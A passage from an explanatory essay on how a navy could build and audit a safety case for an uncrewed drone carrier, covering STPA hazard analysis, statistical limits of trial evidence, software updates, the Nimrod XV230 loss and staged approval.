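| Links | Losing contact does not make the ship dangerous | Trials at sea that cut every link at the worst moments | Jamming may coincide with a fault that the trials left out |
| Emergency stops | Each stop works when the normal software has failed | Repeated stops with the main computer off or sending false data | The stop and the software may share a part that nobody has noticed |
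| Damage | Fire or flooding does not spread harm beyond the ship | Full-size fire tests; flooding trials | A weapon hit may destroy the sensors and pumps as well |
| Security | An intruder cannot take control or release a weapon | Attacks by independent hackers and boarding teams | A hostile state may have more time and money than the testers |
| Software changes | The other eight claims remain true after each update | A record of every version; repeated tests | A small change may alter behaviour that nobody thought to retest |

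The munitions claim concerns accidents, and the navy would still need a separate weapons review of any drone that selects its own targets.

The wording of a claim affects how hard it is to prove. The table's claim about links follows the rule from Brettin and colleagues that a vehicle must be able to reach a safer condition by itself. The navy can test that by cutting the link on purpose, but it could not prove that the radio link will never fail.

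Some claims also need a time limit. If jamming blocks satellite positioning, the ship can estimate its position from its own motion sensors, but the error typically grows by 0.1 to 1 nautical mile per hour, according to Arnaoot. After ten hours, the carrier could be ten nautical miles from its estimated position, which is tolerable 50 nautical miles offshore but not in a strait.

### One unsafe command

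Engineers have to find out what could make each claim false. In one established method, they take each part in turn and work out what would happen if it broke. In *system-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), they look instead for ways that people and machines might give an unsafe command or fail to give a necessary one. The UK Ministry of Defence allows either method. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* cites a literature review in which STPA was the only method researchers had applied with explicit attention to communication between a ship and its remote operations centre.

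STPA has four steps. Here they are for a launch that the air supervisor approves while a robot is in the aircraft's path:

1. Define the losses to avoid. A collision could destroy the aircraft, start a fire among fuelled aircraft, or throw wreckage onto a boat alongside.
2. Map who controls what. The air supervisor approves the launch, and a computer on the carrier releases the aircraft. The deck-robot supervisor directs the robots and can veto the launch. Both supervisors rely on pictures and position reports that arrive by radio.
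3. Identify when a command would be unsafe. Approval is unsafe if a robot is in the path, if it comes before a robot has finished crossing, or if it stays valid long after anyone last checked the deck. Withholding approval could be unsafe too, if the waiting aircraft blocks a landing by one that is short of fuel.
4. Work out how a sensible supervisor could come to give the unsafe command.

The fourth step produces the most useful results. A robot that measures its position by counting wheel turns might slip on a wet deck, and the display would then show it three metres outside the path when it is actually inside it. A robot that loses power might disappear from a display that shows only working robots. If the display is five seconds out of date, a robot moving at 1.5 metres a second has travelled 7.5 metres further than it shows. The deck-robot supervisor might also send a robot to pick up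 a loose chain just after the air supervisor has checked the path. In that case every machine works as designed and both supervisors act reasonably, so a search for broken parts could miss the danger.

To guard against these scenarios, the launch computer could refuse to release an aircraft unless sensors beside the path had shown it clear within the last half-second. The sensors would work independently of the robots' position reports, and the computer would treat missing data as an obstruction. Approvals would expire after ten seconds, and robots could not enter the path while an approval was valid.

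Suppose a robot is in the path at one launch in 1,000, and the supervisor misses it one time in ten. With 48 launches a day, the ship would launch an aircraft into a robot nearly twice a year. If the separate sensors missed only one robot in 1,000, this would happen about once in 570 years. But if the sensors' computer used the same position reports as the supervisor's display, both would tend to miss the same robots, and the collision rate could be much closer to twice a year.

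Spray could set off false alarms in the sensors that block launches. If the sensors wrongly blocked one launch in 20, supervisors would face two or three a day and would soon want a way to switch the sensors off. The safety case would have to cover that switch as well.

### How much a clean voyage proves

Trials at sea provide direct evidence, but it accumulates slowly. If critical failures happen at random at a constant rate, the chance of seeing none in *n* hours is *e* to the power of minus the rate times *n*. Setting that chance to 5 per cent gives a simple rule:

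95% upper bound on the hourly failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

If the true rate were higher than this, there would have been at least a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure.

On the second leg of its 2025 voyage, *Defiant* covered about 1,000 nautical miles, which would take about 100 hours at an assumed 10 knots. If we also assume that nothing critical failed, the upper bound on the rate of critical failures is 3 per cent an hour, or one every 33 hours on average. *Defiant* may be far more reliable than that, but this voyage alone is not enough evidence of that.

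Showing that critical failures happen less than once per 10,000 hours would take 30,000 hours without one, or about 3.4 years of continuous running. One failure during that time would raise the requirement to about 47,000 hours, or 5.4 years. The target is modest, since a ship that only just met it would have a critical failure about every 14 months.

The Department of Defense standard generally treats "improbable" as less than one in a million and requires each programme to document its numerical definitions. If the navy applied the one-in-a-million figure to each launch, it would need three million launches without an accident to show that the ship met it, which would take 171 years at 48 launches a day.

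Several ships sailing at once could collect the hours faster, but only if they were alike. Records from *Defiant* and *Seahawk* might support a claim about equipment the carrier shared with them, such as a type of generator, but they would provide almost no evidence about its flight deck. The rule also treats all hours as equal, though 100 hours off the American west coast in September include no typhoons, jamming or aircraft landings.

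### What simulation and component tests can add

For some claims, the navy should count trials instead of hours at sea. An emergency stop, for example, matters only when someone uses it. If 3,000 stops in a row succeed, the same rule shows that the stop fails less than one time in 1,000. At ten minutes each, the tests would take about three weeks. The navy could test the launch sensors the same way on land, with robots of every type in the path and hoses to imitate spray.

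Engineers can combine such results in a *fault tree*, a diagram of the failures that would have to occur together to cause an accident. The diagram can support a claim about events too rare to observe, as in the calculation for launches. The estimate assumes that the failures are independent, and it is less reliable if they are not.

Simulation can cover far more situations than trials can. A thousand computers, each running one simulated ship at normal speed, would log 30,000 hours in 30 hours. The navy could not add these to its hours at sea, because a simulator contains only the hazards its designers put in. Simulation is more useful for finding failures. Engineers might vary the speed, angle and timing of a crossing boat 100,000 times and find 40 cases in which the carrier turned too late. They could then stage a few of those cases at sea. If the real ship behaved as it had in simulation,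 the navy could put more trust in the other results.

A ship can also assess its risks during a voyage. Gezer and colleagues designed route-planning software that gives hazards such as collision and grounding a score between zero and one. It combines the scores and rejects any leg of the route on which the result rises above a fixed limit. If a leg scored 0.2 for collision and 0.1 for grounding, the combined score would be:

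1 − (1 − 0.2) × (1 − 0.1) = 0.28

With a limit of 0.25, the ship would look for another route. The score depends partly on expert judgement, and the formula treats the hazards as independent even when something like fog makes both more likely, so the score is not the probability of an accident. Gezer and colleagues demonstrated the planner only in a simulated harbour entry. Such software might help the carrier stay within its operating limits, but the navy would still have to show that the limits were safe.

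### Why a software update weakens old evidence

A 3.4-year trial would count in full only if the ship stayed the same throughout. If developers replaced the navigation software every month, each version would run for only about 730 hours, too few on their own to bring the upper bound below 0.4 per cent an hour. The navy could not freeze the software for years either, because that would leave known faults and security holes unfixed.

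Developers can preserve some of the old evidence by showing what an update does not affect. If a new route planner cannot alter the separate controller that limits rudder and speed, earlier tests of that controller remain valid. Developers can also repeat every earlier test and run the new version alongside the old one, with the new version's outputs disconnected. In a month, they could compare the two versions' decisions on more than 1,400 launches. But this comparison would not show how the new version would handle the consequences of its own decisions, because the old version would still be in control.

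The standards require some of this discipline. The UK Ministry of Defence requires a record of the exact configuration of each system a contractor delivers. ASEMS lists changes that should lead to a revision of the safety case, including new activities, a different operating environment and new information from accidents. The Department of the Air Force's test-centre rules call for people to reassess risks and accept them again after a system changes.

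Learned software makes it harder to tell what a change has affected. A programmer who alters one rule in ordinary software can often list everything that depends on it. If developers retrain a camera system to recognize kayaks, it may also become slightly worse at recognizing ferries, and reading the code won't reveal this. If learned software gave commands aboard the carrier, the ship would need separate equipment to block any command outside the limits people had set.

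### When a safety case becomes paperwork

Critics object that a safety case can become a document that people sign but don't use. Their best evidence is the loss of a British Nimrod patrol aircraft, XV230, over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006. The aircraft caught fire shortly after refuelling in the air, probably because fuel had reached a hot air duct, and all 14 people aboard died.

BAE Systems and the defence ministry's project team drew up a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the Nimrod Review, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" in his 2009 report. BAE Systems had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and 30 per cent unclassified. Many of those involved treated the safety case as paperwork because they assumed that an aircraft type that had flown for 30 years was safe. Haddon-Cave concluded that careful work would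 have revealed the danger and prevented the loss of XV230.

The safety case for an uncrewed carrier could fail for similar reasons. Employees of the company that wants to sell the ship might write it, and people who set out to prove that something is safe tend to collect evidence in its favour. Officials might also take a few months at sea without an accident as proof of safety, though 2,000 hours without a critical failure would leave the upper bound on the failure rate at 0.15 per cent an hour, or one critical failure every four weeks.

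Defenders of safety cases reply that independent people should try to refute the argument. British practice now provides for this. The ministry, rather than the contractor, appoints the independent safety auditor, and the contractor must give the auditor reasonable access to its safety records. ASEMS calls for people to keep trying to refute the case throughout the system's life. An official who rejects specialist advice must record why, and more senior people must endorse that reasoning if the same warning keeps recurring.

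Auditors of the example ship would need both independence and the power to run their own tests. The Nimrod project also had an independent adviser, the company QinetiQ, but Haddon-Cave found that it had failed to check BAE Systems' work properly. The ship's auditors might leave a disabled robot in the launch path during a trial, without warning the supervisors, and see whether anything stopped the launch.

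The ministry also requires large projects to compare their safety case reports with an ideal one, using a Safety Case Maturity Tool. The comparison may reveal gaps, but a project could easily start working for a good score instead of a safe ship. Haddon-Cave wanted shorter and clearer documents. A *command summary*, which British contractors may have to supply, partly meets that aim by listing the assumptions and limits for safe use. On the example ship, it could be a two-page list at each supervisor's console.

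### Approval in stages, and grounds for withdrawing it

A navy can also avoid giving its approval all at once. ASEMS suggests ten points in a major project that call for a new safety case report, from the first business case to disposal. Arnaoot proposes a similar progression for autonomous ships, starting with small vessels in controlled waters and ending in international waters. The example ship might go through five stages, with illustrative tests for moving on:

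| What the ship may do | What it must show before the next stage |
|---|---|
| Sail with engineers aboard and no aircraft | Every emergency stop and fallback state works at sea |
| Sail with nobody aboard in a closed test area | 1,000 hours without a critical failure |
| Launch and land one unarmed aircraft at a time | 300 launches and landings without an accident |
| Fly eight aircraft, first unarmed and then with dummy weapons | The team copes with faults that auditors have planted |
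| Deploy with live weapons beside its warship | Continued approval depends on regular review |

By the same rule as before, 1,000 hours without a failure give an upper bound of 0.3 per cent an hour on the chance of failure. That may be good enough for a closed area, where a failure would probably hurt nobody, but it would not justify sending the ship into a busy strait. Each stage should expose other people to no more danger than the evidence so far can justify.

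Projects sometimes pass a milestone with information missing, provided the ship stays within temporary limits. Under ASEMS, officials should consider whether such limits might interact. For example, one limit might forbid landings in waves above two metres, and another might forbid armed aircraft from diverting to a civilian airfield. If the waves rose above two metres while an armed drone was in the air, the drone would have to ditch to stay within both limits.

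The navy should also decide beforehand what would make it withdraw approval. Suppose the safety case claims a rate of one critical failure in 10,000 hours. If that were true, the chance of at least one failure in the first 1,000 hours would be about 10 per cent, so a single failure could be bad luck. The chance of two or more would be about 0.5 per cent, so after a second failure in that period the navy should stop relying on the claim. Some events should end flight operations the first time they happen, such as an emergency stop that does not work or a weapon that arms itself without approval.

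If the navy withdrew approval during a voyage, the carrier would recover its aircraft, secure its weapons and go home under closer supervision, perhaps with engineers aboard. In Britain, the defence regulator can withdraw the approvals needed to operate equipment.

In wartime, commanders may want to keep using the ship even if its safety case concludes that it is not safe enough. ASEMS allows a duty holder to do this. Unacceptable risks go to officials at about the rank of rear admiral, who can agree in writing to run them for reasons such as overriding military necessity. With an uncrewed carrier, more of the extra danger would fall on fishing and merchant crews who had no part in the decision, whereas on a crewed warship much of it falls on sailors who have joined the navy and know about it.
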